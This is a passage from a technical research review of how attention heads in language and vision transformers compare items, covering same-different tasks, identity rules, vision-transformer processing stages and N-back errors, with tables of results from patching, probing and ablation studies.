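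| Average | 2.49 | 1.51 | 62% |

The average over heads suggests a mild preference for tokens with the query's tag, but none of the heads has a mild preference. Averaging over examples might similarly obscure a preference in head 0. A head that always attended to tokens tagged +1, whatever the query, would also average near 50%, because the query tag is +1 in half of the examples.

Both kinds of preference need only a simple content term. If v is the tag of a token, a head can use the score

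s = c · v_query · v_token

Equal tags give a score of c and opposite tags give −c, so matching items get more weight when c is positive and non-matching items get more when c is negative. A large enough gap between the two scores makes the weight on one group negligible. In head 1, the ratio between the two average weights corresponds to a gap of about 36 points.

To test whether the model used the query, Kawata and Suzuki swapped query tokens between examples and changed nothing else. The mean squared error rose from 0.0144 to 0.775. This shows that the model depends on the query, but it doesn't show what each head contributes. The role of head 1 is particularly unclear, since the correct answer doesn't depend on the tokens it attends to.

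With only two tags, all the items that don't match the current one share the other tag, so they form a single group. In a stream with many different letters, a head that prefers non-matching items would spread its weight over all the other letters unless a position term narrowed the choice.

### Identity rules in language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which a model must use the location of a match. The prompt gives two examples of a rule, such as cat–sun–cat for ABA or sun–cat–cat for ABB, and the model must complete a third. The tokens are random English words or parts of words, so their meaning doesn't help. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right answer 95% of the time.

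The researchers found three types of heads, which work one after another:

| Type of head | Layers | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third item of each complete example | The earlier item that equals it |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Third items of the complete examples |
| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | First item of the incomplete example for ABA, second for ABB |

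Only the symbol abstraction heads compare items directly. The researchers hypothesize that these heads' values contain the matching item's position within the example instead of its identity. The output would then mean "same as the first" or "same as the second" for any pair of words. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small similarly pass on the position of a match and little about the item itself.

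The patching test uses a carefully chosen minimal pair:

| Rule | Complete example | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat–sun–cat | pen–hat | pen |
| ABB | sun–cat–cat | hat–pen | pen |

The third item is "cat" in both examples, and the answer is "pen" in both prompts. If a head's output encoded only the word, copying it from the ABB run into the ABA run would change nothing. If the output encodes "same as the second", the answer should shift towards "hat". Yang and colleagues found this shift for heads in early layers at the third items, and for heads in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the incomplete example.

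For each type, ablating the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead ablated the least important heads in the same layers, they had to ablate almost all heads to get the same result. The patching and ablation tests each used only 20 prompts, although the attention maps averaged 1,378 prompts per rule.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Scores for the two behaviours had a correlation of only 0.13 across the model's heads. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads retained some information about the particular words, so they were not fully abstract.

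Every complete example in this task contains exactly one match. The heads show which earlier item equals the third, but the model never has to determine whether a match exists. The task therefore doesn't show how the model would represent "different" if all three items differed.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on a version with one complete example. Three heads in layer 1 attended from the third item to the item that matched it, and patching their outputs shifted the answer as expected. The other two types did not appear. Instead, later layers transformed the vector at the final position so that the rule determined which of the two words became the answer.

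To measure how far a model relied on an abstract rule, they subtracted the average ABA vector at the third item and added the average ABB vector, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave the answer for the other rule. It depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

| Different tokens | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
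| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

Li and Webb measured these rates when each model first reached 95% accuracy. The models with 100 tokens and two rules could solve new problems, so they must have used something other than the abstract rule. Much longer training raised their flip rate. Restricting each token to a single role in training, either A or B, also discouraged the abstract solution and reduced the flip rate to nearly zero.

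Attention was not necessary for a high flip rate. A plain feed-forward network that received all the tokens at once reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its best accuracy. A high flip rate therefore shows that a model's answer depends on an abstract representation of the rule, but it does not show that an attention head detected the match.

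### Splitting an attention score into features

An attention map shows where a head put its weight, but not which properties of the two items produced the score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with query-key attributions. Working at Anthropic, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe the residual stream as a sum of a few active features, such as "yellow" or "name of an aunt or uncle". Before the softmax, the score for query position i and key position j is then

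s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b z_a(i) z_b(j) (f_a · W f_b) + bias and error terms

Here z_a(i) is the strength of feature a at position i, f_a is its direction in the residual stream, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is one feature pair's contribution to the score, so researchers can list the pairs that raised or lowered it most.

Suppose "yellow" has a strength of 2 at the query, "banana" has a strength of 3 at the key, and their interaction through W is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. The weight "banana" gets also depends on the scores at the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself explain how positions compete for weight.

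Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that retrieve "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, without changing the values, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical names for aunts. In this case, properties of the attended word itself help to attract the weight, unlike in the simplest induction heads.

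In a variation with "Aunt Mary Sue", two feature interactions contribute independently to the same score. After the second "Aunt Mary", the feature "Mary" in the query interacts with "token after Mary" in the key, as in the two-step induction circuit. The feature "name of an aunt or uncle" also interacts with itself across the query and key. Pairs that mix the two, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

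The closest case to a same-different judgement is the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", which Haiku answers with "Yes". If the colour is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of heads attend from the colour word to "banana" under opposite conditions:

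| Heads | "Yellow" with "banana" | "Red" with "banana" | What their output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Raises the score | Lowers the score | A plausible property |
| Discordance | Lowers the score | Raises the score | A discordant statement |

The comparison happens in the attention scores, and the group of heads that attends determines which signal reaches later layers. As in the one-layer N-back models, a match has to change the attention weights. But yellow and bananas go together because of what the model has learned about the world, not because they are identical.

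The researchers tested this circuit causally by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, without changing the word "yellow" in the prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. The same asymmetry applies to judging whether two objects are the same, because a difference in either shape or colour makes them "different".

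The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", a feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the earlier "5" to raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores. With "6", the effect is reversed. The researchers examined only attention patterns and attributions for these sums, so the causal evidence comes from the banana question.

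## How do vision transformers divide attention between two objects they compare?

When a vision transformer compares two objects, each head divides the attention from each object's patches among that object, the other object and the background. Lepori and colleagues measured this division in 2024 and found that it changes from layer to layer in the most successful models. In early layers attention stays within each object, in middle layers it goes to the other object, and in the last layers nearly all of it goes to the background.

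Networks can also learn the same-different relation without attention. Convolutional networks, an older type of vision network without attention layers, could often judge stimuli like those they were trained on but did much worse on a different family of stimuli. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reviews these failures and argues that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network across many small tasks.

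### The images and the models

The 16 shapes and 16 colours give 256 different objects. Lepori and colleagues placed two of them in random positions on a white background and trained each model on 6,400 such images, half "same" and half "different". They varied each pixel's shade randomly around the nominal colour, so a model couldn't succeed by comparing single pixels. In match-to-sample, one pair is always in the top left corner and the other can be anywhere else.

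They also aligned the objects with the patches. The main model, CLIP ViT-B/16, cuts an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each object fits inside exactly four of them. Every patch therefore belongs to one object or to the background, which makes it easy to add up attention by object.

CLIP had already learned to match 400 million images with their captions. The researchers then fine-tuned it by training it further on the same-different images. They did the same with models pretrained in other ways, and trained one model from scratch.

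### Attention through the layers of CLIP

CLIP ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, with the layers numbered from 0. The different kinds of attention peak in this order:

| Where an object's attention goes | Peak in discrimination | Peak in match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Its own patches | Layer 3 | Layer 3 |
| The other object in its pair | Layer 6 | Layer 5 |
| The other pair | – | After layer 5 |
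| The background | Layer 10 | Last |

Lepori and colleagues call the first half of the network the perceptual stage and the second half the relational stage. This order suits match-to-sample, where the model must judge each pair before comparing the two judgements.

Four randomly chosen heads, examined on one image, illustrate how attention changes across layers. The layer-1 head compares the patches of each object from left to right. In the layer-5 head, all four patches of an object attend to one another. The layer-6 head attends from each object to the other, and the layer-10 head seems to use object and background patches for storage.

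The peak at layer 6 reflects a real preference for the other object, which covers only four of the 196 patches and would get about 2% of the weight under uniform attention. Attention to the background starts to rise around layer 4, and after layer 6 the objects' patches give it nearly all their weight. This shift is harder to interpret because the background covers 188 of the 196 patches, so uniform attention would give it 96%.

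Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model shifts its computation to registers, background patches that it uses to store information. Their scores don't test this directly. A patch receives information from the patches it attends to, so heavy attention from the objects to the background shows that the object patches receive information from the background. Showing that information about the objects moves into the background would require measuring how much the background patches attend to the objects.

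### Which models show the two stages?

The two-stage pattern is clearest in the models with the most pretraining data:

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two stages | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 400 | Yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 142 | Yes, less clearly | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet (class labels) | 14.2 | Loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
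| DINO (no labels) | 1.28 | No | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE (hidden patches) | 1.28 | No | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | No | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Lepori and colleagues think the amount of pretraining data matters more than the method. DINO and MAE fit this view, because they learned from the same number of images by different methods and neither shows the stages. But the three models that do show the stages differ in both method and amount of data, so the table can't fully separate their effects.

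A clear division into stages isn't necessary for high accuracy. MAE, which learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, mixes attention within and between objects throughout the network. Yet on both tasks it beats the ImageNet model, which loosely shows the stages.

The stages don't guarantee generalisation either. The last column gives accuracy on 1,024 computer-rendered images of tabletop objects that could be rotated or partly hidden. The models judged these images without further training, and only CLIP did better than chance. DINOv2 performed at chance even though its attention followed a similar sequence on these images.

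Photographs make the comparison harder because one object can look quite different in two of them, so "same" no longer means having the same shape and colour in the image. *Same or Not?* (2025) introduces 561,000 questions about whether two similar-looking images show the same physical object, across different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds.

### Swapping shapes and colours

To find out what the perceptual stage produces, Lepori and colleagues looked for a part of the residual stream that holds only colour and another that holds only shape. Suppose the base image shows a red triangle and a blue one, so the correct answer is "different". The researchers take the colour part of a blue object in a second image and copy it into the red triangle:

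h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the vectors at the patches of the two objects, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the colour subspace. If the subspace holds colour, the model should now treat both triangles as blue and answer "same".

The second image is also a "different" image, so copying the model's overall judgement of it wouldn't produce the new answer. The researchers find the subspace by training separately at each layer, and they shuffle the source object's four patches during training. The swap can therefore succeed only if every patch carries the colour of the whole object, which could result from attention within objects.

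In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, swapping either property changed the answer as expected without disturbing the other. Swaps that used the wrong object from the second image failed. This control matters because a trained search for subspaces can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, a criticism the researchers acknowledge.

From layer 5 on, the swaps in CLIP did no better than chance. This is surprising if the comparison happens at layer 6, where attention to the other object peaks, because heads that read colours and shapes from the objects' patches at that layer should still respond to a swap at layer 5. The model may have already combined the two properties in a form that this method can't separate. The comparison could also begin earlier, since attention to the other object rises steadily before its peak. The layer where this attention peaks is only a rough guide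 to when the comparison happens.

### Colours and shapes that don't exist

If the comparison were fully abstract, any vector could serve as a colour, as long as both objects had the same one. The researchers tested this by inserting new vectors into the colour or shape subspace of both objects. Two identical vectors should turn a "different" image into a "same" one, and two unlike vectors should do the reverse. The results for CLIP on discrimination depended on how the researchers made the vectors:

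| New vector | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Sum of the vectors of two real objects | Changed it most reliably |
| Average of the vectors of two real objects | Changed it less often |
| Each number drawn from the range found in real objects | Limited success |
| Each number drawn from a standard normal distribution | No success |

All the methods worked best at layers 2 and 3. The comparison doesn't depend on having memorised particular objects, but it doesn't work on arbitrary content either, so Lepori and colleagues call it "somewhat abstract".

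Sums and averages also preserve the differences between an object's four patches, while the random methods put the same vector into all four. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the result, because a version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches, where each object fits into one patch, gave broadly similar results.

Models that kept shape and colour more separate also generalised better. The researchers fine-tuned six models on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. The models with the most successful swaps did best on new combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours. With only six models, other differences between them could explain this trend.

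### Adding "same" or "different" to a pair

For the match-to-sample task, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the model's intermediate judgement about each pair from that pair's patches. In CLIP, the probe's accuracy peaked at about layer 5 and stayed at that level through all later layers.

The probe also supplies two directions in the residual stream, one for "same" and one for "different". Take an image with two matching pairs, to which the correct answer is "same". The researchers add the "different" direction to the patches of one pair:

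h_new = h + d_different

If later layers use this direction, adding it should change the model's answer to "different". At layer 5 it reliably did, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, so the answer didn't change just because a vector was added.

After layer 5, the intervention's success dropped steeply, although the judgement could still be decoded with the probe. By then the model has probably already passed the judgement on, so the copy at the objects' patches no longer affects the answer. Attention within pairs also peaks at layer 5 in this model, so the exchange between the two objects coincides with a judgement that later layers use.

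The method worked very well in DINOv2 and much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE models. Halving or doubling the added vector didn't help much in the DINO and ImageNet models. All three models still answered 87% to 94% of the match-to-sample images correctly, so they must represent the pairs' relations in some other way, perhaps one that depends on the objects' appearance.

### Rewarding the staged pattern

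The experiments so far used models that could already do the task. Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the staged attention pattern helps a new model learn the task. They trained models from scratch on images with only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, and added one or both of two rewards to the training objective.

The attention reward applies to a random selection of four, six or eight heads in certain layers. In layers 3 to 5 it encourages attention within each object, and in layers 6 and 7 attention to the other object. In match-to-sample, it also encourages attention to the other pair in layers 8 and 9. If S_ℓ is the average share of attention that the selected heads in layer ℓ put in the intended place, the model pays a penalty equal to the average over these layers of

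1 − S_ℓ

For example, if the selected heads in layer 6 give the other object an average of 70% of the objects' attention, that layer contributes 0.30 to the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the objects match, and it doesn't specify which patches of an object a head should attend to.

The feature reward encourages the model to keep shape and colour apart. At layer 3, one probe has to read the shape from the first half of each object vector, and another has to read the colour from the second half. The rewards had these effects:

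| Reward | Discrimination: test | Discrimination: new combinations | Match-to-sample: test | Match-to-sample: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate features | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

In discrimination, either reward alone raised test accuracy to about 94%, but the attention reward helped more with new combinations. Rewarding only attention within objects gave 88.8% on the test images, and rewarding only attention between objects gave 91.1%. Because each half of the attention reward had such a large effect alone, it is hard to say which part of the sequence matters most.

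In match-to-sample, the attention reward alone left the model at chance on new images. Its accuracy on the training images rose from 49.2% to 66.1%, so it had memorised some of them without learning the rule. The model needed both rewards to reach 94.1%. The right attention pattern can therefore help a model learn the relation but is not sufficient, because a head that attends to the other object also needs usable information there.

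A second set of runs shows which parts the match-to-sample model needed. With every reward in place, test accuracy in this set was 91.4%:

| Part left out | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate features | 50.1% |
| Attention to the other object in the pair | 49.9% |
| Attention to the other pair | 83.2% |
| Attention within the object | 87.7% |

Learning depended on attention between the two objects in a pair and on features that could be compared. The reward for comparing pairs was largely unnecessary, perhaps because the model learned to compare them by itself once it had the judgements about each pair.

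### Objects and relations in vision-language models

Minegishi and colleagues found a similar order of processing in vision-language models. In their version of match-to-sample, a model chooses between an image with the same pattern as the samples and one that reuses the samples' objects. They took the vector at the last token of each image and measured, layer by layer, which option resembled the samples more.

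In roughly the first 30% of the layers of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, the vectors for the samples were more similar to those for the option that reused their objects. In later layers, they were more similar to those for the option with the same pattern. This change came at about 45% of the depth in the 4-billion-parameter version and never happened in the smallest version, which chose at random. The researchers consider these stages close to those in CLIP. But similarity between vectors shows only how a layer organises the images, not which patches its heads attend to.

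They then patched single heads in Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google with 30 layers. Head 12 in layer 28 had the strongest effect in favour of the relational option, and head 11 in layer 12 had the strongest in favour of the reused objects. Removing the three most important relational heads lowered the share of relational choices from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Removing them had no effect when the model could reason step by step before answering.

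The patching doesn't prove that these late heads compare relations. The researchers copied activity between two prompts that differed in whether the relational option was image A or image B. A head that only passes on the letter of the chosen answer would also produce a large effect, and removing it could also reduce the accuracy of direct answers to chance. Two results make this explanation less likely to be complete. In several other models, the strongest head lies much earlier, at 51% to 74% of the depth. Removing the relational heads from Gemma also lowered its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, more than removing random heads did.

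Small changes in appearance can disturb the relational stage. When Minegishi and colleagues randomly varied the objects' colours and sizes, Gemma-4-E4B's share of relational choices fell from about 75% to about 50%, even though the objects stayed within categories such as "red" or "small". In a related test that varied only size, the late layers also distinguished the relational option less clearly.

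*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tests whether it matters where heads attend during a comparison. It studies heads that attend from a second image to the first in two vision-language models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers either spread each head's attention evenly over the first image or shuffled it among that image's patches. Both interventions kept the total attention to the first image the same, but accuracy on two of the three sets of questions fell by 15 to 32 percentage points. The amount of attention one image gives to another therefore doesn't fully explain the answer.

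The heads partly follow visual salience. The first image normally contains a single marked reference point. When the researchers drew identical markers at distractor locations, attention moved to one of those markers (36%, compared with 8% on the reference point), and the model changed its answer. On the third set, which required semantic comparisons, interfering with these heads changed accuracy by at most 3.6 points, so the models must have made those comparisons another way.

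Total attention is more informative when a model has to choose between whole images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks heads by how often the right image receives the most attention. In all four models tested, the best heads lie in a narrow band of middle layers, and head 10 in layer 21 ranks first. Some of these models share a language model, which explains part of the agreement, but the rankings are also similar across models with different language models.

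### Does attention differ between "same" and "different" images?

The scores from CLIP can't answer this question, because they average over both kinds of image.

Unlike the one-layer N-back models, vision transformers also have feed-forward blocks, so they can solve the task without attending differently to matching and non-matching objects. A head can fetch the other object's shape and colour using the same attention weights every time, and a later block can compare them with the object's own. The attention reward encourages this solution because it favours as much attention as possible to the other object, whether or not the two match.

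Still, there are reasons to expect a difference. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied whether models encode that two patches belong to one object. This kind of grouping differs from comparing, because two identical red cars are "the same" in this report's tasks but their patches belong to different objects. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked people a grouping question, whether two dots lay on one object or on two. People took longer when the picture contained several objects of one category, so similar objects seem to make grouping harder.

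Li and colleagues could predict from DINOv2-Large's features whether two patches belong to the same object with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different object". Their best probe multiplies features of the two patches. A probe that only adds them did worse, as the argument about additive readouts in one-layer models would suggest.

Another test image contained two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, even across objects. In the middle layers, it separated the individual cars, including the identical ones. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. If attention followed this signal, matching objects would receive more attention from each other than non-matching objects would in the early and late layers, but this difference would be smaller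 in the middle layers.

However, the link to attention is weak. In the middle layers, the correlation between the attention weights and the probe's scores was 0.16 in one case and 0.20 in another, so the scores account for about 3% to 4% of the variation in the weights. Li and colleagues point out that attention has many other functions.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested the effect of similar objects on a larger scale. A probe recognised that two patches came from different objects 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was still 12.6 points when the distance between the patches was held constant. A simple measure of similarity between the two patches' vectors showed a gap of only about 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance alone doesn't account for the effect.

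For large objects, the average probability that the probe assigned two patches to the same object also fell with distance, from 0.74 for close pairs to about 0.50 for distant ones. These results show what a probe can decode when models without same-different training process photographs, so they give only indirect evidence about attention in CLIP.

The images that Lepori and colleagues designed could directly test whether attention weights depend on whether the two objects match. The same two positions can hold identical objects, objects that differ only in colour, or objects that differ only in shape, so distance and size stay constant. If the weights differ between these cases, researchers could copy them from a "same" image into a "different" one to see whether the model uses the difference in its answer.

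## Do language models fail at N-back because attention misses the target?

In Gong's study of 15 language models, a model's most important heads had usually attended to the target when it missed a match, and to the lure when it mistook a lure for a match. The study tested whether N-back errors occur because attention is too imprecise to pick out the target, or because other letters interfere with the decision after the model has found it. Some models aren't doing the task in their instructions at all, so that possibility has to be considered first.

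The debate began when Gong and colleagues tested ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its d' fell sharply between N = 1 and N = 3, where it was about 1. They had chosen a d' of 1 as the sign of a capacity limit, so they concluded that the model could hold about three items, much like a person. The limit remained when they told the model whether its last answer was right, and when they asked it to reason step by step. But the prompt asked for the reasoning after each answer, which was too late to help with that letter. GPT-4 did far better, but the cost kept them from testing it beyond N = 3.

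Newer models have little trouble at these values of N. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and 50 people ten memory tasks, including 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. All nine models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were close to perfect on all three. The result for the small models is surprising because the similar Llama 3.1 8B retrieved the right letter only 14% of the time on 2-back in an earlier study by Hu and Lewis. The studies presented the task differently, which may explain much of this gap. When Hu and Lewis had their models recite the last few letters before each answer, even the weak ones improved greatly.

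### Some models do a different task

A person who answered a 2-back task by comparing each letter with the one just before it would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Hu and Lewis looked for this kind of error in eight models. They gave each model instructions and a worked sequence of 24 letters, and had it name the earlier letter in every answer. Five of the models show the range of results:

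| Model | Right letter, 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

To find out which task a model was following, the researchers gave it 2-back instructions and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answers for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Qwen 1.5 14B gave the 1-back answers the highest probability, even after the worked sequence. Gemma 2 27B also favoured the 1-back answers with only the instructions, but switched to the 2-back answers after the worked sequence. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers from the instructions alone.

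When Qwen 1.5 14B produced its own answers, it named the letter one place back almost every time. The researchers had it practice on sequences of only four letters and corrected its mistakes, but in ten attempts it never got two sequences in a row right. A memory limit is an unlikely cause, because the model had so few letters to keep track of.

Gemma 2 27B started the 2-back sequences with the right task, but about halfway through, its answers began to fit the 1-back task better. Hu and Lewis suspected that its own errors were causing this shift, so they replaced its earlier answers with ones they had written. The more 1-back answers they included, the more often Gemma continued with 1-back answers, despite the instructions. Correct answers had a weaker influence. A few early errors can therefore lead a model into the wrong task, and its average score will then look like evidence of a memory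 limit.

Llama 3.1 70B retrieved fewer letters correctly as N grew, even though it assigned the highest probability to the answers for the correct N at every N from 1 to 9, so confusion about the task doesn't explain every decline. At N = 10, it retrieved the right letter 57% of the time, and its same-different judgments were correct 72% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "different". Worked examples of every task from 1-back to 10-back raised retrieval accuracy to 72% and judgment accuracy to 85%.

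If a model is doing the wrong task, low attention to the target doesn't measure its precision, because the model may be attending very precisely to the letter one place back. Within each family, the better model had the higher peak in mean retrieval attention: 71.98% in Qwen 2 72B against 38.95% in Qwen 1.5 14B, and 8.52% in Llama 3.1 70B against 4.86% in the 8B version. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen 2 72B despite its lower peak, perhaps because the Llama models spread retrieval over many heads with small weights, but Hu and Lewis did not test this.

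### Precision and interference

For models that follow the right task, the two explanations are easiest to compare on a lure trial. In the 2-back stream d–h–m–d, the target for the last d is h, and the first d is a lure.

The precision account comes from Gong and Zhang's work on small transformers. Suppose a head puts 0.45 of its weight on h and 0.40 on the d beside it. The head then reads a blend of the two letters, and the d makes the trial look like a match.

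On the interference account, a head could put 0.90 of its weight on h and the model could still answer "match". Other heads may have written information about the earlier d into the residual stream at the query item's position, and later layers may use it.

Xiong and colleagues argue that interference between items limits the models' recall. They tested a varied set of pretrained models and found that performance fell as the memory load grew. The recency of the items and the statistics of the stimuli also biased performance. People show the same effects. The models' representations of several items overlapped, so a model had to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. Models with better working memory also tended to score higher on standard benchmarks.

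Errors that favour recent items don't settle the matter, because imprecise attention would also spill onto the target's neighbours. Average attention, which peaks at the target but puts some weight on the neighbours, doesn't settle it either. Gong therefore looked separately at the trials that the models got wrong and derived these predictions:

| Test | Precision account | Interference account |
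|---|---|---|
| Attention on errors | Off the target | On the target |
| Information needed for the right answer | Not specified | Present inside the model |
| Sharpening attention | Should help | Should help less than removing other letters |

### Performance and lure errors in 15 models

Gong tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and four Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence. The model's preference for "match" over "no match" at each letter served as its response. Gong set the threshold for answering "match" on 200 sequences and then used 1,000 others to test each model at each N. Sensitivity fell with N in all three families:

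| d' | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| Median of 15 models | 2.57 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.28 | 2.42 | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

With a neutral threshold, the median corresponds to about 90% correct at N = 1 and 60% at N = 6. The largest model has a big advantage at N = 1, but most of it is gone by N = 3.

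Lures caused most of the errors. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures directly next to the target position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

The kind of drift that Hu and Lewis found can't explain these results, because the prompt showed the correct answer to every earlier letter, so the models never built on their own mistakes. Gong also checked which k-back rule best fitted each model's answers, and it differed from the instructed rule in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or above. Chat versions of the Qwen2.5 models, which received one letter per turn, declined in much the same way.

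This check doesn't rule out every wrong task. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of about 88% of true matches and 79% of lures, almost as if they had been asked whether the letter had appeared recently. No k-back rule describes that behaviour, but the 2-back rule would still fit it best if "match" answers were somewhat more common for matches than for lures. The lure errors could therefore come from interference or from a looser rule that doesn't require the exact position.

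### Where attention goes when the answer is wrong

To find the heads that matter, Gong patched single heads between sequences that differed only in the target letter. One head usually dominated, and it was the same head at every N. At N = 2, patching this head alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model. Gong then checked whether the five most important heads gave the target's line at least as much attention as the lines directly before and after it:

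| Trials | How often the heads attended to the target |
|---|---|
| Matches, answered correctly | 88–91% |
| Non-matches, answered correctly | About 25% |
| Matches, answered "no match" | 84% at N = 2, 93% at N = 3, 92% at N = 4 |
| Lures, answered "match" | 4–9% |

These figures are medians over all models except GPT-2 Large. The first two rows show that the heads attend mainly to letters that match the query letter, which on a match trial include the target.

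The third row is the best evidence against the precision account. When the model missed a match, the heads attended to something other than the target only 16%, 7% and 8% of the time at N = 2, 3 and 4, so they attended to the target about as often as when the model recognised a match. But Gong's rule doesn't account for the size of the weights, so the target could still have received much less attention on the missed matches.

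Gong then trained a classifier to find where the right answer was lost. It learned to predict "match" or "no match" from the outputs of the five heads on correctly answered trials. On 41–57% of the missed matches, the heads attended to the target, but the classifier predicted "no match" from their outputs. On another 27–43%, it predicted "match", and the right answer was lost in later layers.

On lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target 91–96% of the time. Attention missed the target on these trials because the content term outweighed the position term. Gong doesn't count this as a failure of precision, though, since a head that matches on the query letter should attend to the lure. On this reading, the model's mistake is to accept a letter in the wrong position.

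Showing that attention to the lure causes the error requires knowing where the heads attend when a model correctly rejects a lure. If they attend to the lure just as often, the difference between right and wrong answers must arise later. The 25% figure for correct non-matches can't be used to check this, because it combines lures with ordinary non-matches.

### Does the model know where the matching letter was?

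A model can attend to a lure and still answer correctly if it encodes the lure's distance. To test whether the residual stream at the query letter contains this information, Gong trained a linear probe on it to distinguish matches from lures. Both kinds of trial contain an earlier copy of that letter, so the probe can succeed only if the residual stream also reflects the copy's position.

Gong scored the probe and the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1:

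| Measure (medians) | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| AUC of the probe at its best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lure errors that the probe correctly identified as lures | 95% | 86% |

The probe performed at chance on the input to the first layer, which contains only the query letter, so the models must compute the information the probe detects in their layers. This information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. In most cases, the models represented the fact that the matching letter was in the wrong place, but their answers barely reflected it.

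The evidence is weaker for some models. At N = 3, the probe identified only 53% to 59% of the lure errors in the three smaller GPT-2 models and 61% in Pythia-70m. These models may not have had reliable information about the letter's position on the trials they got wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, the probe identified 99.8% of the lure errors at N = 2 and 95% at N = 3.

### Sharpening attention and removing other letters

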